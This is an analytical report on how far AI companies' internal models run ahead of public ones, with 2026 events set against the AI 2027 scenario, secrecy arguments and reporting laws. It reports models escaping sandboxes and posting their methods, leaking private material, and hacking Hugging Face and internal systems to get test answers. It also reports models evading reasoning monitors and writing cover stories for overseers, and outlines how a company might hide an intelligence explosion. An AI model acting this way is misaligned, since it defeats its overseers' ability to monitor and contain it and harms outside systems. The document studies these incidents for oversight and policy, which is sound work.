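He also expected the gap to grow. He predicted that once a company had AGI, its leaders would try to keep it secret for longer while using it to automate research, because they would fear a public backlash and faster competitors. He thought companies could keep the secret unless the training was hard to hide, for example because the model had to learn from millions of customers. The cases up to 2026 are weak evidence for or against that prediction, because they predate when he expected companies to change their behaviour.

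### Company statements and frequent releases

Companies have sometimes said that their public models are nearly as good as their best internal ones. In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that the models in its labs were not that far ahead of what people could use for free. Three months later OpenAI released a preview of o1, which was far better at mathematics than anything the public had. Murati may still have been right about finished models, if we don't count research models that worked but weren't ready for customers.

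In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had an internal model, Model 2, that was stronger than the models it sold. A company has little to gain commercially from telling customers that they aren't getting its best model, so this kind of admission is more believable than an assurance that no stronger model exists.

The rapid releases of autumn 2026 seem to support the view that internal models are not far ahead of public ones. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of the month, about two months after people began using the first Astra.

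The frequency of releases doesn't measure the delay before each one. A company could release a new model every two weeks even if each had been finished nine months earlier. Estimating the delay requires knowing when the company had the model. For Gemini 4, the reported start date of pre-training is much better evidence of a short gap than the number of models Google released.

Frequent releases limit how far a company can fall behind its rivals without anyone noticing. Within ten days in November, customers could compare the newest models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and none was far ahead. If one of the three was holding back a much stronger model, it was choosing to compete with one roughly equal to its rivals'.

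### From months to capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough way to convert a delay into a difference in ability. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, six months equals about 7 points, and Kokotajlo's three to nine months equals 3.5 to 10.5. The 15 weeks between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 equal 4 points, and Carbon's 13 days equal half a point.

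Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169. A customer whose model was six months out of date would be somewhat more than five points behind.

The conversion assumes steady progress, but new models arrive in jumps. Five points is more than four months of progress at the average pace, yet Fable 5.2 came out only about two months after Astra. In the weeks before Fable 5.2's launch, Anthropic probably had a model several points better than any public model, although the delay alone would have suggested a lead of about one point. The average may also be out of date, because METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's scores have been rising almost twice as fast since October 2025.

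A single score also hides differences between subjects. OpenAI's Olympiad model might have been a year ahead of public models in mathematics but no better at writing software. Converting months into points would hide both that difference and the gap in hacking ability between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

Two models with the same score can also differ considerably in practice. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the index, but when Epoch AI's staff graded both on tasks from their own work, Astra averaged 65%, 17 percentage points below Fable 5.2 (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). An index that scores two such different public models about the same can't be used to measure precisely how much an unreleased one would help a company's researchers. Seven index points for six months is a reasonable guess for a typical model and half-year, but individual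 models may be far from it.

### AI 2027's releases against events

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has released Agent-1 and Agent-1-mini to customers by December 2026, the month before it withholds Agent-2. Real events have matched this scenario only in part.

| Forecast in *AI 2027* | Events up to 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The leader is 3–9 months ahead of its competitors | The top American companies were 0–2 months apart in early 2026 and still close in November |
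| The leader releases a new flagship in early 2026 because rivals have caught up | Companies released models often, and more than one company led during the year |
| The leader first cites danger to withhold a model in January 2027 | Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
| A much cheaper model puts the leader far ahead again in late 2026 | Cheaper models appeared, but no company moved far ahead |
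| The leader withholds Agent-2 in January 2027 and uses it for research | Too early to judge |

The forecast was right that companies would keep releasing strong models through 2026, that competition would shape what they sold, and that they would update models so often that "finished" would lose much of its meaning. Lifland and Kokotajlo count the growing frequency of releases as evidence for the last of these predictions.

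The predicted size of the leading company's lead is the clearest miss. In the February 2026 review for the AI Futures Project, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the top American companies were zero to two months apart. One reader replied that it no longer made sense to call any company the leader, because each was ahead in different areas. Later events mostly support this view. Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's index in October, and by mid-November Fable 5.2 was first, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Gemini 4 Neon third.

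In April 2026, Anthropic kept its best model off the market, about nine months earlier than OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. Anthropic did so despite much closer competition than OpenBrain faces, which doesn't fit the story's pattern of OpenBrain releasing a model whenever rivals get near. The decision resembles OpenBrain's initial withholding, but Anthropic began selling a model of the same class within four months, whereas OpenBrain never sells Agent-2.

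The late-2026 prediction has come only partly true. OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, alongside GPT-6.2 Astra, and Neon did coding work about as well as Fable 5.2 at roughly half the cost per task. That is far short of the tenfold saving predicted for Agent-1-mini. No model released by early December left competitors far behind, though the forecast runs to the end of the month.

Agent-1 is also hard to match to a real model. Another reader of the AI Futures Project review pointed out that, on a graph published with the scenario, Agent-1 can reliably do coding tasks that take a person between 40 and 167 hours. By that standard, neither Agent-1 nor Agent-0 existed at the start of 2026, when Agent-1 was supposed to go on sale. However, the graph contained an error that made the forecast look more aggressive than the model behind it, which weakens the objection. Lifland and Kokotajlo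 found that progress on coding tasks was 66% of the pace on the faulty graph but 104% of the pace on a corrected one.

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February that, overall, the quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. By July, preliminary analysis of new data had raised this to about 75%. If the whole scenario had run at 75% of its speed since its publication in April 2025, the events of January 2027 would happen in August 2027. The absence of a real Agent-2 in January 2027 would therefore not show that the forecast about withholding was wrong.

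Research speed may be closer to the schedule in *AI 2027*, which has a multiplier of 1.9 by the end of 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought reality was behind the scenario. METR's October estimate for Anthropic implies a higher multiplier of about 2.6, though that figure is very uncertain.

The main prediction about releases remains untested. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent project that follows the scenario's forecasts, has a "Not Yet Testable" status for such cases. In the scenario, OpenBrain releases no major new model to customers between late 2026 and July 2027. A few weeks without a release in January would be weak evidence for the prediction, since Mythos-class models took 15 weeks to reach the public even though there was no plan to keep them secret indefinitely. A gap similar to the scenario's at all three leading companies would be very different from the autumn of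 2026, when each released a new flagship within the same ten days.

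## When is a model held back because it is dangerous?

A company that withholds a model often has two reasons. Criminals could misuse the model if it is good at hacking, and rivals could use it in their own research. Keeping the model in-house addresses both problems, but the company needs to mention only the first. This is why *AI 2027* puts "responsibly" in quotation marks when OpenBrain withholds Agent-2.

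Outsiders therefore learn little from a company's stated motive and have to look at what it does. A company that fears misuse has reason to let trusted defenders use the model, and to sell it once the safeguards are good enough. A company that wants a research lead will keep the model away from rivals however good the safeguards are. A company that fears misalignment, meaning that the model itself might act against its makers' intentions, should also restrict its own staff's use, even though that slows its research.

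OpenAI's GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, is an unusually simple case. The model was too weak to speed up anyone's research, so OpenAI can hardly have withheld it to gain a research lead. In February OpenAI published a small version and withheld the full one, fearing that people would use it to write fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some critics called the delay a publicity stunt.

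### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview mainly because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone undetected for 27 years. Outside testers found that the model could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but that it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox, a sealed-off computer for testing.

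Other dangers mattered much less to the decision. Anthropic thought the risk from new kinds of biological and chemical weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone, though it was quite uncertain about this. According to a footnote, the company's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. Withholding it was a judgement call, so outsiders can't check the decision against a published rule.

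Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, got access, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic probably wouldn't have included Google, one of its main rivals, if its main aim had been to keep a research tool from competitors. However, the terms allowed only cybersecurity work, so Google wasn't allowed to use the model to build better AI.

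The research benefit also looked modest at the time. In the first weeks of internal use, there were several claims inside Anthropic that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or of a different kind. Anthropic estimated that the model less than doubled the company's overall rate of progress. Research could still have been a motive for withholding it, since even Agent-1 gives OpenBrain a multiplier of only 1.5.

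Anthropic may also have held back Mythos Preview because of its cost. Once their free use ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Fable 5 cost less than half as much, yet Anthropic still planned to remove it from subscription plans after two weeks until it had enough capacity. A company short of chips might have sold very little access to Mythos Preview even if the model had been harmless.

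### How Fable 5 reached the public

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it said it wanted to offer models of the same class to all its users once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. For Fable 5, it built classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests. Requests about hacking, and most requests about biology or chemistry, go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

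Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around the safeguards for a range of harmful tasks. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic also deliberately blocked many harmless requests, because it preferred to release early with crude safeguards rather than wait for precise ones.

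The release supports Anthropic's account, since a company that mainly wanted a research lead would have had little reason to sell Fable 5 so soon. But money may have affected the timing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, notes that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to list its shares. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, told Nolan that the reason was greater confidence in the safeguards. Both explanations could be true, because Anthropic doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch, and a coming share sale is a good reason to hurry that work.

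One of the classifiers serves both motives. It is meant to detect attempts to distil Fable 5. Anthropic says it worries that companies in authoritarian countries could copy the model's abilities and release them without safeguards, but the classifier also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors. It would work in much the same way if protecting that lead were its only purpose.

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed an export control that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than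 99% of the time, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

### Why OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

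OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. In one test, Astra had built a chain of exploits that let it run commands on a computer when the browser opened a web page. The company still declined to say when it would release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It released Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning.

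A model rated Critical can be released, but only with safeguards that make the risk of severe harm small enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several layers of them. The company trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests more reliably. In tests where attackers tried to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still got through, OpenAI also used classifiers and stricter limits for risky accounts. It gave the most advanced hacking features only to a small group of testers at first, and planned to extend them to defenders later.

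OpenAI also had to guard against Astra acting on its own. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left them a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. The company also added monitors that read Astra's reasoning and can stop it mid-task.

The monitors may not be very reliable, though. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects monitoring to keep getting harder, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*.

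GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had turned off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access. Even so, this went further than the April result, when Mythos Preview had beaten only the institute's small, weakly defended network.

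Anthropic withheld a model that its own policy allowed it to sell, and five months later OpenAI sold one that was probably better at hacking. The level of danger can't explain both decisions. By September OpenAI had stronger safeguards, and it also had more to lose by waiting, because Fable 5 was already on sale. Both companies eventually sold a general version with limits on hacking and gave vetted defenders a less restricted one.

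The best evidence that danger affected these decisions is that OpenAI also restricted its own work. After some of its agents broke into another company's systems, it paused certain frontier training for two weeks. In August it stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules, and it delayed some larger training runs until the 28th. A company seeking a research lead has no reason to do this. The disruption was limited, however, because OpenAI's teams quickly moved most of the idle chips to other models.

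### What Axios reported in November 2026

For the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions about holding models back. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely.

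According to these sources, people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. Some want companies to stop training new models entirely. Others want companies to keep the most capable models internal and give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics.

The fears are mostly about control. The sources said the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Employees also worry that executives will choose profits over safety, which here would mean releasing a model too early rather than hoarding it.

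An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed the pre-training of a recent model to improve security. Neither company said whether it would stop releasing its best models.

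The report is good evidence that the debate exists but weak evidence about how it will end, because the sources are anonymous and alarmed people are more likely to talk to a reporter. "Far more powerful" comes without a test score, so readers can't tell whether the gap is a few weeks of progress or a year. Some of Mills's public evidence is mathematical, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That proof came from an unreleased research version of Claude, which settles a question that Landymore's account left open. But skill at mathematics doesn't show that a model is too dangerous to sell.

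### What safety frameworks require in-house

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the abilities they consider dangerous and the precautions they will take. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve of these frameworks. Nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Amazon, xAI and Naver gave conditions for halting a release but not for halting development.

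Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated "High", one level below "Critical", needs full safeguards before release but only suitable security controls during development. OpenAI can therefore use such a model for research before it has built the safeguards required for release. A "Critical" model needs safeguards during development too, whether or not the company plans to release it.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, surveyed companies and found that their practices varied widely. One company had no formal risk rules for broad internal use, while another required the same effort as for a release. One finished its outside safety tests before broad internal use, and another only afterwards. OpenAI answered that it had no Critical models and expected to update its framework before it built one, but by August 2026 it could not rule out that Astra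 was Critical.

Both leading companies tightened their rules for internal use in 2026. Anthropic introduced its 24-hour review with Mythos Preview and plans to repeat it for later models. OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them. The companies wrote these rules themselves and, subject to any legal duties, can change them.

### Too dangerous to release, but safe to use?

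A model that is too dangerous to sell may also be too dangerous to run in thousands of copies on its maker's servers, depending on the kind of danger.

Keeping a model in-house removes most of the danger of misuse. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use the model for a serious attack. A million customers would include about ten such people, while a company with 3,000 employees would probably have none. The company still has to stop anyone from stealing the weights.

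Withholding a model does much less against misalignment, because a model can act against instructions even if it has no customers. OpenAI makes the same point about Astra. For example, OpenAI paused training because agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible.

Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use of Mythos Preview. In one test, an early version was told to escape from a sandbox and send the researcher a message. It did both, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Another early version published internal technical material online that an employee had wanted kept private.

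Defenders of internal use can reply that staff are fewer than customers and easier to monitor. A company can record every session and stop the work without any customers losing access. The Mythos Preview incidents partly support this. Anthropic noticed the problems during monitored use and changed the model's training, and nearly all of the incidents involved versions earlier than the final one. If Anthropic had sold the first working version, many more people would have encountered these faults.

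But a small staff can run very many agents, as OpenAI's researchers already do. People can't read that much output, so they depend on AI monitors, which Astra can sometimes evade. OpenAI now also runs similar monitors when customers' agents use tools, so in this respect internal use is no longer much easier to watch than customer use.

Staff may also trust a better model too much. As Mythos Preview proved reliable, Anthropic's employees gave it more access and checked on it less often. The company called it the best-aligned model it had released and also the one that probably posed the greatest risk from misalignment, because a more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions it goes wrong.

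The reply is convincing when the danger is misuse, or a fault that staff can notice and correct. It is much weaker for the models that Mills's sources describe, which hide their reasoning from the people watching them. Such a model would still have access to its maker's code and training systems if it were used only internally. If a company said it couldn't control a model and then used it heavily for research, outsiders would have good reason to doubt that the company withheld it because it was dangerous.

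## Could outsiders tell that a much stronger model was running in-house?

Outsiders would probably hear that a company had a stronger model than any it sold, but they could easily misjudge how much stronger it was. In 2026, outsiders learned about internal models from the companies, their staff, outside evaluators and one serious accident. None of these provided a regular measure of what the models could do. If research inside a company were speeding up, the news could also be badly out of date by the time outsiders heard it.

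### The case that a company could keep the secret

The 2025 essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues in detail that an intelligence explosion could be kept secret. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI systems so fast that capability rises far beyond the earlier trend. The essay describes a secret one as somewhat unlikely, but plausible and worrying.

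The author expects AI systems to do most of the work, and a very small team of scientists could direct thousands of them, so few people would need to know about the stronger model. The usual argument against such secrecy is that hundreds of employees would have to know, and some would talk. An AI worker can't go home or meet a journalist, and its employer can record everything it does, interrogate it and erase its memory. The same surveillance would make human researchers miserable and slow.

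The company would still have to manage the rest of its staff. The author suggests moving junior researchers to unrelated teams, since a sudden wave of departures would look suspicious. AI systems could watch the company's computers for attempted leaks and help managers keep likely whistleblowers off sensitive projects. Isolated teams normally work less efficiently, but AI assistants could give employees access to a particular secret only when their work required it. One reviewer of the essay doubted that companies would reorganise like this, saying that they respect employees' wishes and change slowly.

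Outsiders could learn little from the company's buildings. The company would finish most of its data centres before the intelligence explosion began, and a data centre that serves a weak chatbot looks much like one that runs powerful research agents.

An employee who did speak out might not be believed. People have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI that "our model is massively speeding up research" would sound like one more. The author thinks a claim that the AI had harmed someone would carry more weight. If the explosion took only a few months, the public might not react in time even to a warning it believed.

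The weakest part of this case is the idea that AI workers keep secrets better than people do. An early version of Mythos Preview posted details of its own sandbox escape on public websites. Replacing staff with agents leaves a company with fewer people who might talk, but it also adds thousands of systems that might do something visible on the internet.

### Money, spies and leaks

The essay also lists objections to its own argument, including that a company has to keep raising money, which is easier if investors can see a product. Its central guess is that an intelligence explosion would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. By September 2026, Anthropic had more than that in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so money is a smaller obstacle than it seemed in 2025. A company that needed new investors would have to show them something, so more people would know about the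 model.

Another objection is that training a powerful model might require data from millions of customers. This would make secrecy much harder if customers had to use the best model, but a company that could learn enough from people using a slightly weaker model could still hide the stronger one.

Foreign intelligence agencies would probably discover the project too. That makes a covert project less attractive to a government, but it doesn't help the public much, because spies seldom publish what they find. In *AI 2027*, China knows about Agent-2 but Congress does not.

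One reader of the essay objected that competition would reduce the value of a secret lead, since cheap models can do much of the work of expensive ones. The reader also pointed out that if only one or two companies could attempt an intelligence explosion, governments would know which companies to watch.

Another reader suggested that whistleblowers bring proof, such as logs of the model doing research on its own or extensive internal correspondence. This is a good answer to the problem of hype. The leak in *AI 2027* works because the *New York Times* gets a memo and test results. The reader also pointed out that a company could spread fake leaks about intelligence explosions so that people would dismiss a real one.

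These objections make it hard to believe that a company could hide such a project from everyone for years, but they are much weaker against the claim that it could hide the extent of its progress from the public for six months.

### What a six-month delay hides

Suppose a company always releases a model six months after its own staff start using it. At the normal speed of research, the public model is six months of progress behind the internal one, but if research runs five times as fast, it is 30 months of normal progress behind.

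The change is hard to see from outside while it is happening. In the table below, the company's research speeds up fivefold on 1 January. It releases a new model every January and July, six months after finishing it. Progress is counted in months of research at the normal pace, starting from the public model of the first January.

| Date | Best internal model | Newest public model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
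| January | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| April | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| July | 36 | 6 | 30 |
| October | 51 | 6 | 45 |
| Next January | 66 | 36 | 30 |

Staff see 15 months' worth of progress every quarter. Customers get an ordinary improvement in July, because the July model dates from before the speed-up. An outsider who judged the company by that release would conclude that nothing had changed, although its researchers had just made 30 months' worth of progress in six months. The public model improves by that amount in a single day the following January.

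Releasing models more often would make the jumps smaller, but with a six-month delay customers would still be 30 months behind. Internal models may also improve in smaller steps than public ones. Kwon and Casper note that companies can adjust internal systems continuously because no customers need a stable version of them.

The essay's commenters disagreed about how large the jumps would feel. One argued that a slow, predictable acceleration would not seem sudden, and that a more capable AI isn't always much more useful. That is a fair point about the shock to customers, but it doesn't help an outsider trying to find out in April what model the company has in-house.

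An information advantage of a fixed number of months also covers more progress as progress speeds up. In *How useful is the information you get*, published by Redwood Research, Buck and Anders estimate what an outside safety researcher would gain from working at a frontier company. Buck's median guess is that it would be as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. At twice the normal speed, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic, 2.5 months contain five months of normal progress. At five times the normal speed, they contain more than a year of normal progress.

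Buck already talks to many people at these companies, so the figure would be larger for most members of the public. The figure also covers much more than capabilities. Buck and Anders think employees' most valuable private knowledge is about how companies train models to behave well and how they respond when models don't. They believe staff learn about new capabilities only slightly earlier than outsiders, since companies now release models soon after finishing them.

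They give OpenAI's o1 as an older exception. By their count, OpenAI kept it secret for ten months, starting with a project called Q* that existed by November 2023. OpenAI had probably improved the model a lot before releasing it in September 2024, so this gap is less certain than GPT-4's seven months.

### How outsiders learned about internal models

Most of the news about unreleased models in 2025 and 2026 came from the companies themselves. OpenAI announced its Olympiad model, Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview and disclosed Model 2, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind credited mathematical results to unreleased models. The companies chose what to disclose and when, so outsiders usually heard about a model's best results.

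News of an in-house model sometimes got out early. Several days before Anthropic's announcement on 7 April, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #162* about the company keeping Mythos internal. But outsiders couldn't read the full test results until the announcement.

Staff also talked to reporters, but these interviews don't give a reader enough to estimate the release gap. In July 2026 Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would rather give most tasks to GPT-5.6, the newest model OpenAI had announced, than to a human intern. Brown spoke on the record at a conference where OpenAI was recruiting, so he had little reason to understate the model's abilities. The anonymous employees who spoke to Axios in November described far more powerful unreleased models but gave no scores.

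Evaluators' reports are better evidence. They can correct a company's account of its models, but only if the company cooperates. Anthropic gave METR access to its internal scores and decided what METR could publish. METR found that including unreleased models raised its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration.

### What became known about the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 an accident revealed a model that OpenAI had not announced. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that it had stopped an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It did not know who was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI said its own models had carried out the attack, according to The Record.

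OpenAI (2026) identified GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that OpenAI had described a separate incident the day before, in which a pre-release model escaped from a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions on 23 July, saying that the company was still investigating, and the next day OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date (Fortune, 2026). On 28 July OpenAI said that the stronger model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. It had since deactivated the model. A day later it named METR and Redwood Research as outside assessors.

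OpenAI had published its technical report by 26 August, when Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described its findings. The agents had also broken into OpenAI's own internal systems. By then Anthropic and Meta had said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. In early September, evidence emerged that another group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki page. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to disclose that incident.

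The public learned that OpenAI had a stronger model it never planned to sell 12 days after Hugging Face's first statement. That is shorter than the usual wait for a release. But Hugging Face had noticed the attack and gone public before it knew whose models were involved, which left OpenAI little choice but to explain. The wiki incident suggests that less conspicuous accidents may stay unknown for longer.

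Outsiders also learned little about the release gap from the breach. It showed that OpenAI's models could hack well-defended systems, but one of those models was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that same month. The phrase "even more capable" could mean slightly better or far better. Even the outside investigators struggled with the volume of evidence, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

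### Why companies advertised models they weren't selling

OpenBrain tells the public as little as it can about its best models. Real companies in 2026 publicised models that nobody could buy, and they had good commercial reasons. Anthropic's valuation more than doubled in the months when it withheld Mythos Preview. Investors and recruits learn from a famous proof or a frightening test result that a company is ahead, even if customers have to wait for the model.

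Disclosure can also improve safety. Anthropic could hardly have organised dozens of companies to repair their software without telling them what Mythos Preview could do. OpenAI says it published its research measurements in September because people need to know how AI is speeding up work inside the laboratories to have a say in it. It wants a rule requiring all frontier companies to track such progress publicly.

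The companies said much less, however, about how they had built their models than about what the models had achieved. Anthropic redacted METR's report to keep such details private, and OpenAI says it will balance transparency against protecting proprietary information. A company can therefore advertise its best model while keeping most of its research advantage.

This openness may not last. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that hiring will matter less once AI can do more of the work, and that leaders may come to fear publicity. News of an intelligence explosion could make rivals race harder or lead a government to shut the company down or take it over. Executives saw how quickly officials can act when the US government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026.

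Buck and Anders expect competition to keep pushing companies towards early release for now. They think this could reverse if one company's AI speeds up its research enough to put it solidly ahead. That company would then have less pressure to release models, and outsiders might also hear less gossip.

Companies will probably keep publicizing what their models can do while they are closely matched and need new money every year. If one company announces a proof and another says nothing, investors may assume that the second has nothing to announce. The incentive to publicize is weakest for a company that is far ahead, has enough money and expects the government to intervene, and such a company would also have the most to hide.

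### Signals and how they mislead

An outsider could compare a company's computing power with the amount it needs to serve customers. A large surplus might mean that a hidden model was doing research. But the outsider would need to know how many requests the company handles and how many chips each request takes, and a company with much better internal models could probably serve its customers with fewer chips than anyone expected. Training and experiments also use a great deal of compute. In Dean's forecast for *AI 2027*, running the AI researchers never takes more than 6% of OpenBrain's total compute, which could easily be smaller than the error in an outsider's estimate.

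Outsiders also can't tell from total compute which model is using it. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, its teams quickly moved most of the idle chips to other models. OpenAI's figures imply that its total compute for reinforcement learning fell by only about 2% that week. Someone measuring its data centres' electricity use would almost certainly have missed the change, which was one of the largest in its research that year.

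Slower releases are easy to observe. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto compared the release dates of flagship models since GPT-4 and found that the intervals had been shrinking, both at individual companies and across the industry. A sudden six-month pause would therefore stand out, but it could mean a failed training run, a chip shortage or a long safety review rather than a hidden model. A company hiding a model could also give a true but incomplete excuse, such as that the model still cheats on tasks. Frequent releases don't rule out a hidden model either, because a company can keep selling small improvements to an old model while its internal one improves faster.

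A fall in hiring, especially of junior researchers, might show that AI had taken over their work. Brown, in the remark about interns, also hinted that OpenAI would offer few human internships. But companies also cut hiring to save money, and a company that wanted to hide AI's role could say it preferred a smaller, more talented team. Hiring can also rise while a company's research speeds up. One Anthropic researcher told METR that new staff were probably the biggest cause of the company's speed-up.

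A drop in published papers has revealed a secret project before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably building a bomb. The change was noticeable because physicists had previously published almost everything. Frontier AI companies already keep many of their methods to themselves, so a small further drop in publishing would be hard to notice. For example, according to Buck and Anders, OpenAI and Anthropic staff knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide compute between a model's size and its training data, before Google DeepMind published them.

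A sudden jump in the quality of a company's products is stronger evidence. If a new model is two years better than the last one, the company must have made that progress before releasing it. But outsiders see the jump only after the delay, so it shows how far ahead the company was months ago. The jump might also come from a single discovery, with research otherwise continuing at its old speed. In the worked example, an outsider could distinguish a single discovery from faster research overall only by waiting another six months for the next release in July.

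Several signals together would be more convincing than any one alone. If a company stopped releasing models, cut its junior hiring and kept buying chips, outsiders would have reason to ask whether it was running a stronger model in-house. They could still be wrong, and a mistake by a government could be dangerous. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have proposed that countries deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that a country might miss a real advance, or might attack because it mistook normal activity for one.

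The best signals are inside the companies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the rate at which researchers complete experiments, the ways those experiments fail, and the share of code and experiment design that AI agents produce. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* adds how researchers spend their time and how much of a research budget goes to capital, such as chips, instead of salaries. OpenAI's September post revealed a more mundane signal that outsiders could not have seen before. Fewer researchers were coming to the sessions where colleagues helped them fix their experiments, and one team had stopped holding them.

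## What must companies tell governments about models they use only internally?

In the May 2027 section of *AI 2027*, Britain's AI Security Institute knows nothing about Agent-2 or Agent-3, even though OpenBrain promised to show it new models before deployment. OpenBrain defined "deployment" as external deployment only, and it has never put either model on sale, so it has kept its promise.

Real laws close part of this loophole. California and New York define deployment as narrowly as OpenBrain does, but they separately require large developers to report on the risks of internal use. European law probably covers internal use too. In all three places, officials mostly have to rely on what the developer chooses to write, and the public sees very little of it.

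Stix and colleagues looked for the same loophole in more than 20 passed and proposed AI laws in the United States and the European Union. In most of them, "deploy" could be read more broadly than public or commercial release. They published their review in April 2025, before California and New York settled on definitions that rule out the broad reading.

### California

California's SB 53, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company "deploys" such a model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy it, unless the access is mainly for evaluation. A large developer must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk when it deploys a model, but not when it uses the model only internally.

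Other duties do cover internal use. A large developer must publish a general framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used in-house gets around the company's oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company gives the office.

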